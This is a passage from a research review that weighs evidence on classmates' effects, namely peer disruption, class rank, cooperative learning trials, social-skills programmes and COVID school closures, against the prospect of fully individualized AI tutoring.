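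Lower test scores explain little of this loss. In the 2016 version, one disruptive classmate reduced scores in grades 9 and 10 by only about 0.02 SD, which would account for roughly 15% of the fall in earnings. The paper tentatively attributes most of the rest to non-cognitive skills, but it has no direct measure of these, and its figures on high-school suspensions fit the idea only partly. If this is right, a study that measured only test scores would miss most of the effect of bad classroom experiences on a child.

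There are remedies other than removing children from shared classes. In earlier work, Carrell and Hoekstra found that the harm to classmates stopped abruptly once the family reported the violence to the court, so protecting one child at home may also help 24 classmates.

Court records are an indirect way to identify disruptive children, and the Florida researchers could not assign children to classes. An experiment in Ecuador avoided both problems. *Disruption in the Classroom* (Carneiro, Cruz-Aguayo and colleagues, 2025) followed children who entered kindergarten in 2012 at 202 schools with at least two classes per grade. A lottery assigned the children to classes every year from kindergarten through sixth grade, so a child who stayed at the same school had seven sets of classmates. Nearly 99% of children went to the class the lottery gave them.

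Each year, teachers listed the five worst-behaved children in their class. The researchers counted a child as badly behaved only if teachers had listed the child in all three previous years. Between 2% and 3% of children met this standard, and more than 95% of those children were boys.

One badly behaved child lowered classmates' mathematics and language scores by 0.011 SD, two by 0.034 SD, and three or more by 0.052 SD. The researchers estimated that the largest drop was about half the size of the effect of having a teacher one SD better. The effect was larger for younger children. A badly behaved classmate in third grade lowered scores by 0.032 SD that year, but this effect had disappeared by sixth grade.

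Carneiro and colleagues also tested self-control, memory and mental flexibility in third and fourth grade, and found no effect on any of them. In sixth grade, they combined measures of depression, self-esteem, grit and belief in one's ability to improve into a score for non-cognitive skills. Having three or more badly behaved classmates lowered this score by 0.133 SD, enough to move a child from the middle of a group of 100 down about five places. Having one had no clear effect. Most classes do not have three such children, so for most children the harm is small. In classes that do, the harm is larger than the average benefit of sociable neighbours in Peru.

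The Ecuadorian results weaken one argument for individual teaching, that slow learners hold back the rest of the class. Persistently low-achieving classmates had no measurable effect on other children's scores. The experiment did not test lessons at each child's own pace, which might help for other reasons.

Software might protect children from some disruption even when they stay in the same room. A boy who throws a pencil case interrupts a teacher's explanation for everyone, but a child wearing headphones may go on with the next problem. Software would help less with fear, because a child who expects to be hit at break will probably have trouble concentrating whether the lesson comes from a teacher or a tablet.

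### High and low in the class

A child can also suffer from classmates who behave perfectly well but get better marks. To study this, researchers have to separate a child's rank in the class from the child's ability, which is difficult because able children usually rank high. Murphy and Weinhardt (2013), in *Top of Class*, an early draft of their study of English schools, explain how the same score can produce different ranks. Here are the test scores of two imaginary classes of ten:

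| Class | Scores, from highest to lowest | Average | Rank of the child who scored 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most children near the middle | 90, **70**, 62, 62, 61, 60, 58, 55, 52, 30 | 60 | 2nd |
| Children split into high and low | 90, 85, 80, 75, **70**, 45, 45, 40, 40, 30 | 60 | 5th |

The two children who scored 70 know the same amount and are equally far above their class average. But one is nearly the best in the class, and the other has four classmates who scored higher.

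Murphy and Weinhardt used national tests taken by five cohorts of English children at 11, the end of primary school, and again at 14. In between, the children moved to larger secondary schools, where most people had never known their old rank. If their old rank still predicted their progress there, it must have changed the children themselves.

In the draft of *Top of the Class*, among children with the same score at 11, those whose primary school rank was one standard deviation (SD) higher later scored 0.07 SD better. As a check on the method, the researchers randomly reassigned children to other schools in the data and found that the recalculated ranks predicted nothing. The published article (Murphy and Weinhardt, 2020) reports effects on test scores, confidence and choice of subjects, with especially large effects for boys. Children who rank high in mathematics may come to think of it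 as their subject, which helps to explain why boys later take more mathematics courses than girls.

Two other studies found similar effects. *Beyond Test Scores* (2025) examines British children who took the 11-plus, an exam that decided who could go to a selective grammar school. Among children of equal measured ability, ranking four places higher in a primary school year group raised the exam score by about 0.06 SD. In Ecuador, where the lottery gave equally able children different ranks, Carneiro, Cruz-Aguayo and colleagues (2025) found that a higher rank improved test scores, self-control and related skills, and happiness. The effect on learning was larger for younger children.

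Schools cannot give everyone a higher rank, because when one child moves up, another moves down. Individual teaching might remove class rank, which would probably please the child who always comes last and disappoint the one who always comes first. It might also bring rank back through percentiles, prizes or a leaderboard. None of these researchers studied children who had no rank, so we cannot tell from their results whether such a child would feel more like the first in the class, the last, or someone in the middle.

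### Why these effects do not give the effect of having no classmates

All of these studies estimated *composition effects*, the effects of having one set of classmates rather than another. Every student in them had classmates, so none of the studies tested the effect of having none. Fully individualized AI tutoring would remove classmates altogether, and a composition effect of any size is compatible with a large loss from that change, no loss, or a gain.

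Suppose half the children in a country are in sociable classes and half are in less sociable ones, and researchers give them all a cooperation test scored out of 100. The table shows three possible scenarios.

| | Score in a sociable class | Score in a less sociable class | Score when taught alone | Composition effect | Average change from being taught alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates of any kind teach cooperation | 62 | 58 | 45 | 4 | −15 |
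| Children learn to cooperate elsewhere | 62 | 58 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Classes of any kind get in the way | 62 | 58 | 66 | 4 | +6 |

An experiment that moved children between the two kinds of class would find a 4-point difference in all three worlds. Whatever every class provides, such as someone to take turns or quarrel with, changes both scores equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Repeating the experiment with a million children would measure the difference very precisely but still not reveal the fourth column.

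The separate effects can't be meaningfully added up to estimate what a child loses by leaving a class. The child loses sociable neighbours (0.067 SD in Peru) and conscientious partners (up to 0.060 SD at the university), but escapes three badly behaved classmates (0.052 SD in Ecuador). Adding these gives a net loss of 0.075 SD, which is meaningless because it mixes social skills, personality and test scores from students of different ages in different countries.

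The sum would be wrong even if every study had used the same test on the same children. The 0.067 SD is the difference between having more sociable and less sociable neighbours, so students with more sociable neighbours are about 0.03 SD above average and the others about 0.03 SD below. If leaving only cancelled these differences, half the students would lose 0.03 SD, half would gain 0.03 SD, and the average student would lose nothing. But this result comes from the method, which would give the same answer even if children without classmates never learned to take turns.

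We can still use composition effects to answer part of the question for a particular child. If a girl in Ecuador with three badly behaved classmates moved to an otherwise similar class with none, her test scores would rise by about 0.052 SD. These studies didn't measure how her scores would change if she then moved from that orderly class to lessons alone, a change that would include whatever the software teaches better or worse than her teacher. If the second move lowered her scores by 0.03 SD, she would still gain 0.022 SD overall, but if it lowered them by 0.10 SD, she would end up 0.048 SD worse off. For a girl with only one badly behaved classmate, the gain from moving to the orderly class is 0.011 SD, so even a small loss from working alone would outweigh it.

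Likewise, a rich child in Delhi who leaves a class of only rich children for software gives up whatever that class would have provided, while one who leaves a mixed class also gives up the contact with poor children that Rao studied.

Classmates could still matter even if changing the mix of classmates had no effect. In *Peer Effects in Active Learning*, Lima, Ponczek and Tavares (2026) studied 132 economics students at a Brazilian university who had been assigned by lottery to discussion groups of about 12. The usual estimate of how much abler group members improve a student's results was close to zero. The researchers then identified students who were likely to grow close, either because they were similar in ability or because the lottery had put them together in several courses. Among weaker students, going from relatively few such companions to relatively many raised exam scores by 6.2%.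 Stronger students showed no detectable benefit.

The participants were adults in a discussion-based course, and all of them had a group. Still, a group's average ability was a poor predictor of what its members did for each other. To learn what children lose or gain without a group, researchers need to compare children who have classmates with children who have none, such as those who stayed home during school closures, away from both friends and bullies.

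## Classroom trials that make students depend on one another

Other experiments keep children with their existing classmates and change what they do together. These trials also cannot show what happens to a child with no classmates, but they help to show which lessons have social benefits that children could lose. Most test *cooperative learning*, which is group work arranged so that each member needs the others to succeed and is responsible for a share of the work.

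### How a cooperative lesson works

In the *jigsaw*, a well-known form of cooperative learning, each child learns one part of a topic and teaches it to the rest of the group. A class of 24 might use it to study how a town gets its drinking water.

1. The teacher makes six groups of four, splitting up friends and mixing strong readers with weak ones.
2. Each group has to draw one diagram of the whole system, and earns a reward if all four members pass a quiz.
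3. Each member gets a text about one part: the reservoir, the treatment works, the pipes or the sewers. Children from different groups who have the same text study it together and plan how to teach it.
4. The children return to their own groups and teach their parts. Only one of the four has read about the sewers, so the other three have to listen to that child, and ask again if the explanation makes no sense.
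5. The teacher walks around asking children at random to explain their group's work, and later gives everyone the quiz individually. A child who has left the work to others will struggle with both.
6. Each group discusses how it worked. The children tell each other what was useful and choose one thing to do better next time.

*Mediators of Effects of Cooperative Learning on Prosocial Behavior in Middle School* (Van Ryzin, Roseth and Biglan, 2020) calls the central ingredient of cooperative learning "positive interdependence", meaning that each child gets closer to a goal when the others do too. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, lists ways to create it, including a joint product, a joint reward, separate roles, and shared materials. Maya and Ben's single sheet of cardboard also made them depend on each other. Teachers also coach social skills, such as checking that everyone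 has understood or encouraging a quiet member to speak.

Suppose the teacher seats the same four children together and gives each the same worksheet. No child needs the others to finish it. The quickest may do the work while the others copy, or all four may work in silence. *Just put them in a group?* (Zagni, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual problems with unstructured group work: some children coast, a few take over, and others quarrel. Van Ryzin, Roseth and Biglan add that such group work, like other casual contact, can reinforce the divisions between social groups.

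### Fifteen middle schools over two years

Van Ryzin and Roseth tested cooperative learning in a *cluster randomized trial*, an experiment that randomly assigns whole schools or classes to conditions. They matched 15 rural middle schools in the American Pacific Northwest by size and demographics, then randomly chose seven to start cooperative learning while the other eight taught as usual. Teachers in the seven schools had three half-day training sessions in the first year and could use the method as often as they liked. The researchers surveyed 1,890 students up to four times between the autumn of seventh grade and the spring of eighth.

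Blueprints' *Cooperative Learning*, an outside review of the research, says that after one school year, students in the cooperative schools reported closer relationships with classmates (by 0.43 SD) and fewer emotional problems (by 0.55 SD). Marginalized students, such as those who had started the year disengaged from their schoolwork, also reported significantly less bullying and victimization (being teased, mocked or picked on), but students as a whole did not.

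The effects were broader after two years. At the reviewers' request, Van Ryzin reanalysed the data using only the students who were in the schools at the start.

| Outcome at the end of eighth grade | Difference in favour of cooperative learning |
|---|---|
| Less bullying of others | 0.89 SD |
| Fewer emotional problems | 0.83 SD |
| More prosocial behaviour (helping, sharing, being kind) | 0.52 SD |
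| More engagement in lessons | 0.52 SD |
| Less antisocial behaviour | 0.48 SD |

These effects are very large for a change in teaching. An improvement of 0.89 SD would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 past about 31 others, whereas having sociable neighbours in Peru moved a student past fewer than three.

The lessons probably kept students from becoming less helpful rather than making them more helpful. Across all 15 schools, average prosocial behaviour fell from 2.54 to 2.38 on a three-point scale over the two years. Together with the 0.52 SD difference, this suggests students in the cooperative schools stayed about where they started while the others declined.

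*A Longitudinal Process Model Evaluating the Effects of Cooperative Learning* (Van Ryzin, Low and colleagues, 2022) studied victimization and stress in the same 15 schools. The lessons reduced both, but had a stronger effect on stress. Stressed students were more likely to be picked on later, but being picked on did not predict later stress. The researchers suspect that milder slights and worries about belonging cause most students more stress than open bullying does. If so, a child who leaves the classroom to escape bullies might still worry about not belonging. But the stress scale was rather unreliable in the first two surveys, so this finding needs repeating.

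### Why the lessons might work

The researchers expected that children who succeed together would like each other more and therefore treat each other better. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The intermediate step here was *peer relatedness*, the feeling that classmates accept you and do not ignore you.

On a standardized scale, the lessons raised peer relatedness, or feeling accepted by peers, by 0.10, and each one-point rise in relatedness predicted 0.19 more growth in prosocial behaviour. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.02, which is only about 6% of the lessons' total effect of 0.33 on prosocial growth. That share is uncertain because children may also feel more accepted after they start helping others.

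Van Ryzin, Roseth and Biglan suggest that the rest may come from new norms among the students, or from teachers who notice and praise kindness. Harris would favour the first explanation. Part of the effect on bullying came through peer relatedness and affective empathy, which is feeling sad when a friend is sad. Students also got better at recognizing what others felt, but this had no effect on how much they bullied.

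The mixed groups may also matter. According to an article in Phi Delta Kappan, bullies tend to attract one another and reward each other's behaviour. A teacher who assigns groups can place a boy from such a clique with three children who don't admire that behaviour. Students in the cooperative schools reported spending less time with peers who fought, stole or skipped school.

### Software that organizes group work

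Teachers in the 15-school trial found cooperative lessons hard to run. Some left out important elements, and others ran out of time. A web platform called PeerLearning.net now does much of the organizing. According to Evidence for ESSA's review, *PeerLearning.net*, the software puts students into groups, sends materials to their devices, times each stage, and guides the discussion at the end. The children have screens, as they would with an AI tutor, but they use them to get instructions for working with each other.

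Two cluster randomized trials have tested the platform in 25 middle and high schools with more than 1,500 students. On average, social relationships improved by 0.46 SD, problem behaviours such as bullying and substance use fell by 0.39 SD, and emotional well-being improved by 0.45 SD. In the first trial, which covered 12 schools and lasted about six months, victimization fell by 0.36 SD.

Students also improved more when their teachers taught more of the lessons. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between schools, because teachers chose how many lessons to teach, and the most enthusiastic ones may have helped their students in other ways.

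The two reviews rate this evidence differently. Evidence for ESSA gives the platform its highest rating, "Strong". Blueprints has certified the earlier 15-school trial but not the 12-school one, citing unreliable measures, incomplete checks that the groups were similar at the start, and too few schools.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Nearly all these results come from students describing themselves. A student who has heard her teacher praise sharing all year may be more likely than a student in a comparison school to agree that "I usually share with others", whether or not she shares more.

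The difference in teaching was also modest. Observers who did not know which schools had received the training found more positive interdependence in the trained schools, but the training explained only about a tenth of the variation between lessons. Such a limited change in teaching seems unlikely to have reduced bullying by nearly a full standard deviation.

Another weakness is the small number of schools. The original sample had 1,460 students in 15 schools. Students at the same school share teachers and influence each other, so they provide much less information than 1,460 students assigned individually. Blueprints reports that between 2% and 11% of the variation in outcomes was between schools. With about 97 students per school, the standard correction divides the sample size by between 2.9 (1 + 96 × 0.02) and 11.6 (1 + 96 × 0.11), which makes the trial about as informative as one with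 126 to 500 individually assigned students. In a trial of that size, an effect has to reach roughly 0.2 to 0.4 SD before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The reported fall in bullying is well above that range. But the researchers' own models did not fully correct for the small number of schools, so the smaller effects may be less certain than they look.

The people who tested the method also had a stake in it. David and Roger Johnson, who developed this version of cooperative learning, trained the teachers in the 15-school trial. On a University of Oregon profile page, Van Ryzin lists developing technology for small-group lessons and assessing its impact as two goals. The results could still be right, but a trial by researchers with no connection to the program would be more convincing.

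Zagni and colleagues, who include Van Ryzin, at least measured what children did rather than what they said. They randomly assigned half of 36 classes of children aged 8 to 12 in northeastern Italy to four sessions with a psychologist and 16 cooperative reading lessons on PeerLearning.net. The other half had their usual lessons. At the beginning and end of the school year, the children played a game in pairs, each with a tablet. To win a marble, both partners had to press a button at the same moment and hold it down. If either let go too soon, they lost the marble.

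Each pair could win up to ten marbles. The researchers scored pairs from 0 to 1, giving the highest scores to those who won many marbles and split them evenly. The average rose from 0.21 to 0.38 in the cooperative classes and from 0.19 to 0.31 in the others, perhaps partly because everyone had played before. When partners split the marbles evenly, one more marble each adds 0.17 to the score, so the cooperative classes' extra gain of 0.06 was worth about a third of a marble per child, out of a possible five.

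Zagni and colleagues assume that the comparison classes did ordinary group work every week, as Italian primary schools usually do. If so, group work alone doesn't explain the small gain, which may have come from the structure of the lessons or from the sessions with the psychologist. None of the trials tested the jigsaw by itself, so they cannot show whether it works better than other kinds of cooperative lesson.

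### Local and refugee children in Turkey

A larger trial tested lessons in *perspective-taking*, the ability to work out what another person thinks, feels and wants. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* (Alan, Baysan and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 6,500 third and fourth graders at 80 Turkish schools, where about 16% of the children were refugees. Teachers in 40 randomly chosen schools taught the new lessons for three hours a week from November to May. In one activity, children read the diary of a pupil starting at a new school, then one by a child whose new friend came from abroad. In another, they guessed what their classmates were feeling.

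The other 40 schools spent the same hours on topics such as hygiene and the environment, or on art and group games. Because children in both sets of schools spent equal time together under a teacher's supervision, any difference between them came from what they did with that time.

To measure violence, the researchers asked an administrator at each school, who knew nothing about the program, to log serious incidents for ten school days. Children in the comparison classes started about 1.9 incidents on average, and the number was more than 60% lower in the classes that had the new lessons. Refugee children in these classes were about 25% more likely to have a local classmate who helped them when they were sad, and they scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on a Turkish language test. Children who had taken the lessons were 7 percentage points more likely to give an unknown child at another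 school some of their tokens in a game where tokens could be exchanged for small gifts.

Yet students did not report significantly less bullying, and teachers did not give them better marks for conduct. The administrators logged only severe incidents, while the survey covered any classmate who regularly hurt or ridiculed the child. The lessons may have prevented fights without stopping mockery. This is another reason to be cautious about the American trials, where the evidence on bullying comes from students' own reports.

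According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey*, the researchers are following the children into middle school to see whether the effects last among new classmates. An AI tutor could teach part of this course, since a child can read a diary or watch a video alone. But the child would still need a classmate to practice guessing what someone else feels and to find out whether the guess was right.

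### Working together, competing, or working alone

Most of these trials compared a new kind of lesson with ordinary teaching. An earlier *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies, comes closer to comparing work with classmates and work alone. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that Roseth and the two Johnsons reviewed 148 studies of more than 17,000 students aged 12 to 15 in 11 countries. The studies compared cooperative goals, where students succeed together, with competitive goals, where one student's success makes another's less likely, and individualistic goals, where each student's success doesn't affect anyone else's, as in fully individualized AI tutoring.

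| Cooperative goals compared with | Advantage in relationships with peers | Advantage in achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive goals | 0.48 SD | 0.46 SD |
| Individualistic goals | 0.42 SD | 0.55 SD |

The achievement figures are of little use for judging AI tutoring, because the review covered eight decades of research, most of it done long before software could adapt to each child. The relationship figures are more useful. They suggest that students get on better when they work toward a common goal than when each works toward their own, though students working toward their own goals often still had classmates around them.

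The figures also suggest that competition is no better for relationships than working alone. Cooperative goals have a slightly larger advantage over competitive goals than over solitary work, though the two comparisons may come from different sets of studies. Still, a child who leaves a class where everyone competes for top marks may lose little of what cooperative learning provides.

The same applies to a class that listens to the teacher and then fills in worksheets. The observers in the 15-school trial would have scored such a lesson zero for positive interdependence, so software could not take that benefit away. A later section covers how much group work ordinary lessons contain.

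Cooperative lessons may not need much time. Teachers in the first PeerLearning.net trial had a target of only two a month, although some schools taught many more. A school that used AI tutors for most subjects could easily fit in two a month. But the students in the trial also spent the rest of the day with their classmates, so they had many chances to use what they had practised. Two cooperative lessons a month might help children much less if they spent their other lessons alone.

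## Long-term studies of social skills and behaviour

The cooperative-learning trials followed students for two years at most, so they cannot show whether a more helpful thirteen-year-old goes on to a better adult life. Other researchers have followed children for much longer, in one case to age 39. Anyone who uses their results as an argument for classmates has to establish three separate claims:

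1. Children with better social skills and self-control do better later in life.
2. Improving those skills improves their later lives.
3. Classmates are what improves the skills.

Calm six-year-olds might do well at thirty only because their parents are calm and prosperous, in which case teaching other children to be calm would not help them. Or teaching children to be calm might work very well, but with an adult doing all the teaching.

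### What behaviour and social skills predict

*The Full Measure of a Teacher* (Jackson, 2019) used the records of about 574,000 ninth graders in North Carolina's public schools. It combined their absences, suspensions, course grades and promotion to tenth grade into a single "behavior index". Students whose index was one standard deviation higher were 15.8 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school on time. Students whose test scores were one standard deviation higher were only 1.9 points more likely to do so. Both figures compare students with similar eighth-grade records and similarly educated parents.

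This comparison favours behaviour somewhat, because a student who fails courses or repeats ninth grade is already behind schedule for a diploma. The index also reflects reliability more than getting on with people, so a lonely girl who attends every day and hands in her homework would score well.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2017) found that social skills predicted wages and full-time work more strongly for Americans aged 25 to 33 who started work in the mid-2000s than for those who started in the mid-1980s. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of all American jobs, while math-heavy but less social jobs shrank by 3.3 points.

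Deming explains this with a model borrowed from international trade. Two colleagues produce more if the better writer does the writing and the better analyst does the sums, but dividing the work takes explaining and listening. Social skills reduce the time and effort this takes, so they are most valuable in jobs where the tasks vary a lot, and to workers who have other strong skills to trade.

The argument depends on machines being bad at dealing with people, which Deming said was true "at least so far". The job figures end a decade before chatbots became common, so they don't show whether employers now want social skills more or less. AI may make people who coordinate others more valuable, or it may take over some of the coordinating. A child who starts school in 2026 will probably look for a first full-time job around 2040, and predicting which skills employers will want by then is mostly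 guesswork.

### Teachers who improve behaviour

To find out whether improving behaviour helps, Jackson studied the ninth graders' teachers. Some teachers' students regularly end the year with fewer absences and better grades than similar students with other teachers. Economists call this difference the teacher's *value-added*, and can also calculate it for test scores. Jackson estimated each teacher's value-added using their classes from other years, so that an unusually good class could not make its own teacher look effective.

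A teacher one standard deviation better than average at improving behaviour raised students' chances of graduating by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for a teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores. Among 1,000 students, that is about 15 more graduates with the first teacher and one more with the second.

Teachers who were good at raising test scores were often not good at improving behaviour, and vice versa. Jackson's 2016 working paper, *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, reports a correlation of 0.22 between teachers' effects on the two, which means that less than 5% of the variation in one is associated with variation in the other. Of the third of teachers who improved behaviour most, 58% were above average at raising test scores, compared with nearly 40% of the third who improved it least. Teachers' effects on test scores and behaviour together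 predicted about four times as much of the variation in their effects on graduation as their effects on test scores alone.

Random error in the estimates makes the overlap look smaller than it is. But among teachers equally good at raising test scores, those with a better record on behaviour improved other classes' behaviour, with no gain in test scores. A school that replaced such teachers with software could lose their effect on behaviour without any change in its test results. Even if Alpha's growth figures on the MAP test were accurate, parents could infer little from them about this kind of loss.

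A lenient teacher might seem to improve behaviour by giving high grades and overlooking misbehaviour. Jackson therefore looked at students' grades a year later, when other teachers graded them. Ninth-grade teachers who raised those later grades also raised graduation rates, by almost exactly the same amount.

A teacher one SD better at improving behaviour raises the behaviour index by about 0.077 SD. If the whole link between behaviour and graduation were causal, graduation should rise by 0.077 × 15.8 percentage points, or about 1.2 points, which is close to the 1.46 that Jackson found. So either better behaviour itself makes students more likely to graduate, or teachers who improve behaviour also improve something else that does.

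Students in Jackson's study were not randomly assigned to teachers, though several checks showed no sign that better students went to better teachers. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (2018) used random assignment to test similar estimates and found that some were badly biased, which gives some reason for caution about Jackson's results.

Two more studies support the main finding. Blazar and Kraft (2017), in *Teacher and Teaching Effects on Students’ Attitudes and Behaviors*, report that upper elementary teachers who raise test scores also often do less for children's behaviour and happiness in class. Rose, in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, found that teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced their students' later arrests, while teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to arrests.

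### Chicago's high schools

Absences and suspensions are indirect signs of how a student gets on with people. *School Effects on Socio-emotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment* (Jackson, Porter and colleagues, 2020) uses students' own answers to a survey that Chicago's public schools run every year. The researchers sorted the questions into two groups. "Social well-being" includes statements such as "I'm good at working with other students" and "I feel like a real part of my school", and "work habits" includes "I don't give up easily".

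The study covered 157,630 ninth graders, of whom 55,560 were old enough for the researchers to see whether they had gone to college. As with the teachers, the researchers estimated how much each school improved its students' answers and test scores compared with similar students elsewhere. Jackson (2021) gives the effects of attending a school one SD better than average on each measure:

| Outcome | School better at social well-being | School better at work habits | School better at raising test scores |
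|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | Up 1.6 percentage points | Up 1.6 points | Up 1.2 points |
| Enrolling at a four-year college | Up 2.9 points | Up 3.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Absences in ninth grade | Down 1.3 days | Down 1.1 days | Down 0.9 days |

The columns overlap because schools that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. A school one SD better on all three raised graduation by only 1.9 points. Test scores were a better guide for schools than for individual teachers, and their effect on graduation was three-quarters as large as that of social well-being. But according to The Hechinger Report's *Three elements of effective schools*, a follow-up by the same team found that students at schools that excelled only at test scores had less impressive long-term outcomes.

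Families choose schools, so the researchers also compared siblings, and students who lived in different school zones. Both comparisons gave similar results. In the working paper, schools that were better at improving social well-being also reduced the share of students arrested at school or in connection with it by 0.65 percentage points, from an average of about 4%.

It is not known what these schools did differently, and Jackson and colleagues say this needs further study. The difference could have been warm teachers, busy clubs, safe corridors or friendly classmates. The survey makes this harder to work out, because several of its statements describe how other people treat the student. If more students agree that "people at this school are friendly to me", they may have gained social skills, or the people around them may be friendlier.

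### Nineteen sessions in Montreal

Of these studies, a Montreal trial provides the most direct evidence that improving social skills changes adult life. *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills* (Algan, Beasley and colleagues, 2022) followed the trial's participants through tax records to age 39.

In 1984, kindergarten teachers in poor neighbourhoods rated how often the boys in their classes fought, defied adults and could not sit still. Researchers picked the 250 most disruptive boys from a sample of 1,037, then drew names from a box to choose 69 who would be offered training. The other 181 received only ordinary schooling.

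The training ran over two school years, when the boys were seven to nine, in 19 weekly sessions of 45 minutes, or about 14 hours in all, at lunch or after school. Each group of four to seven children included one or two disruptive boys, and the rest were boys whom teachers had described as especially kind and helpful. In the first year they practised skills such as inviting a bystander to play or paying a compliment. In the second year they worked on self-control. An adult might act out being tagged first in a game of tag, noticing his fists clenching, working out why he is upset, counting to ten and praising himself for staying calm. The boys then acted out scenes of their own, such as a friend grabbing a ball that one of them had dropped, and tried the new skill in daily life before the next session.

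Between the ages of 10 and 13, the trained boys were 0.16 SD more trusting and 0.15 SD better at controlling aggression. Both differences were slightly larger at 14 to 17. The training had no measurable effect on self-esteem, altruism, closeness to friends or verbal IQ. School grades did not clearly improve in the first few years, and the benefits for schooling and work came later, so a school that judged the program by early grades would probably have dropped it.

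| Outcome | Boys offered training | Other disruptive boys | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school diploma | 45% | 31% | 5% |
| Crimes on record by about age 24 | 1.1 per person | 2.2 per person | 17% |
| Average yearly earnings, ages 20 to 39 | C$34,459 | C$28,752 | 8% |
| Average yearly social benefits, ages 20 to 39 | C$1,507 | C$2,436 | 6% |
| Ever married or in a common-law couple | 32% | 18% | 1% |

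The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one if the training had no effect. The researchers calculated this by having a computer reshuffle the boys between the two groups 5,000 times.

The group of 69 boys was small and the researchers examined dozens of outcomes, so a few of the differences are probably due to chance. The difference in crime could easily be one of them. But the tax records cover 98% of the boys, and the effects came in a believable order, with self-control and trust improving first, then schooling, then work. Algan and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent returned about $11 by age 39. These results don't show how much a quiet girl from a prosperous family would gain from the same sessions, or how much she would lose by missing ordinary practice with classmates.

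### Why the case for classmates is the weakest link

The Montreal boys trained alongside well-behaved schoolmates, and Algan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the schoolmates' influence from that of the training. They think the training mattered more, since the skills it taught changed the most. The boys also did not become closer to friends, and their grades did not rise early on, as they might have if good students had influenced them.

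Even if these arguments are right, other children may still have some influence. A boy can learn how to take teasing by watching someone his own age do it, even if they never become friends. It may also matter who a child's companions are. An older American program, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, gave troubled boys tutoring, medical care and activities such as scouting, and seems to have increased crime among them. This may be because it put these boys together, though they may also have come to depend too much on their counsellors.

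The comparison group is a bigger problem for the case for classmates. The 181 boys who got no training also spent every school day among other children, so the 14 hours of deliberate teaching added something to whatever boys learned from being with classmates.

Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee, randomly assigned 11,571 students and their teachers to classrooms from kindergarten to third grade. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2011) measured the quality of each child's class by how well the classmates scored on tests at the end of it. Children from better classes earned more as adults and were more likely to go to college. Their advantage in test scores faded in later grades, but their advantage in non-cognitive skills lasted. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, these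 skills explained more of the extra earnings than test scores did.

Those scores come from the end of the class, so they reflect the teacher as well as the classmates. Students whose kindergarten teachers had more experience also earned more, so at least some of the effect probably came from adults rather than classmates.

The other evidence on classmates covers only part of how they affect a person's adult life. Carrell and colleagues found that having a disruptive classmate lowered Florida children's earnings as adults, but they did not measure the social skills that might explain this. Shan and Zölitz measured how study partners change personality, but only in university students and for at most four years. None of these studies included children without classmates.

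If most of the benefit comes from adults, a school that uses AI tutors could preserve it by employing good guides. Finding them might be hard, because in North Carolina neither experience, certification, exam scores nor college selectivity predicted which teachers would improve students' behaviour.

If working alone lowered children's behaviour index by 0.1 SD, and Jackson's figures applied to them, about 1.6 fewer in every 100 would graduate on time. A guide who raised the index by the same amount would cancel the loss. Neither number comes from a study of children taught by software, and the real effect of working alone could be several times larger or could be zero.

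## Children taught apart from classmates: closures, online schools and home education

Millions of children have already spent months or years learning without classmates in the room. Governments closed schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, some families enrol their children in full-time online schools, and others teach them at home. Unlike the children in the experiments on classmates, these children had none around them, but much else in their lives changed too.

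| | Who decided | How long it lasted | What else changed | Contact with other children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic closures | Governments | Weeks to about a year | Illness, parents' work, crowded homes, improvised lessons | Restricted everywhere, not just at school |
| Online schools | Families | Often years | Teaching methods, and how much a parent has to supervise | Whatever the family arranges |
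| Home education | Families, often with the child | One year to thirteen | A parent usually teaches, often in a religious home | Clubs, churches and groups of home-educating families |

### Extra weeks at home in Germany

All 16 German states closed their schools in the same week of March 2020. From 20 April, states reopened them at different speeds, usually starting with the graduating grades, so some students were back within five weeks while others waited more than twice as long. In *The youth mental health crisis*, Felfe, Saurer and colleagues (2023) used these differences to separate the effect of school closures from the pandemic's other effects.

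The comparison works like Rao's in Delhi, but with grades and states instead of year groups and schools. Suppose one state brought ninth graders back three weeks before seventh graders, while another brought both back on the same day. If seventh graders were unusually unhappy only in the first state, the extra weeks at home would be the likely reason, because infections and other restrictions there would have affected both grades.

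In late May and early June 2020, 907 students aged 11 to 17 answered the survey. Each extra week of closure lowered their quality of life, a short measure of general well-being, by 0.107 SD. It also raised depressive symptoms by 0.079 SD and behavioural and emotional problems by 0.089 SD, but had no effect on anxiety. If every week had the same effect, four extra weeks would lower quality of life by about 0.43 SD, enough to move a student in the middle of a group of 100 down about 17 places.

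Eleven-year-olds suffered most, losing 0.205 SD a week, and the effect faded by mid-adolescence. It was also larger than average for boys (0.154 SD) and for students in homes with little space per child (0.175 SD). Calls to Germany's largest helpline for children suggest that adolescents who could not go to school were often struggling with family problems, so some of the harm may have come from too much time with family rather than too little with friends.

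Between the last survey before the pandemic and the one in 2020, students' quality of life fell by 0.824 standard deviations. The estimates are imprecise, so school closures could account for anywhere from 31% to all of this drop. The students answered the 2020 survey near the end of the first lockdown, too early to show whether they recovered.

### Younger children, and what happened later

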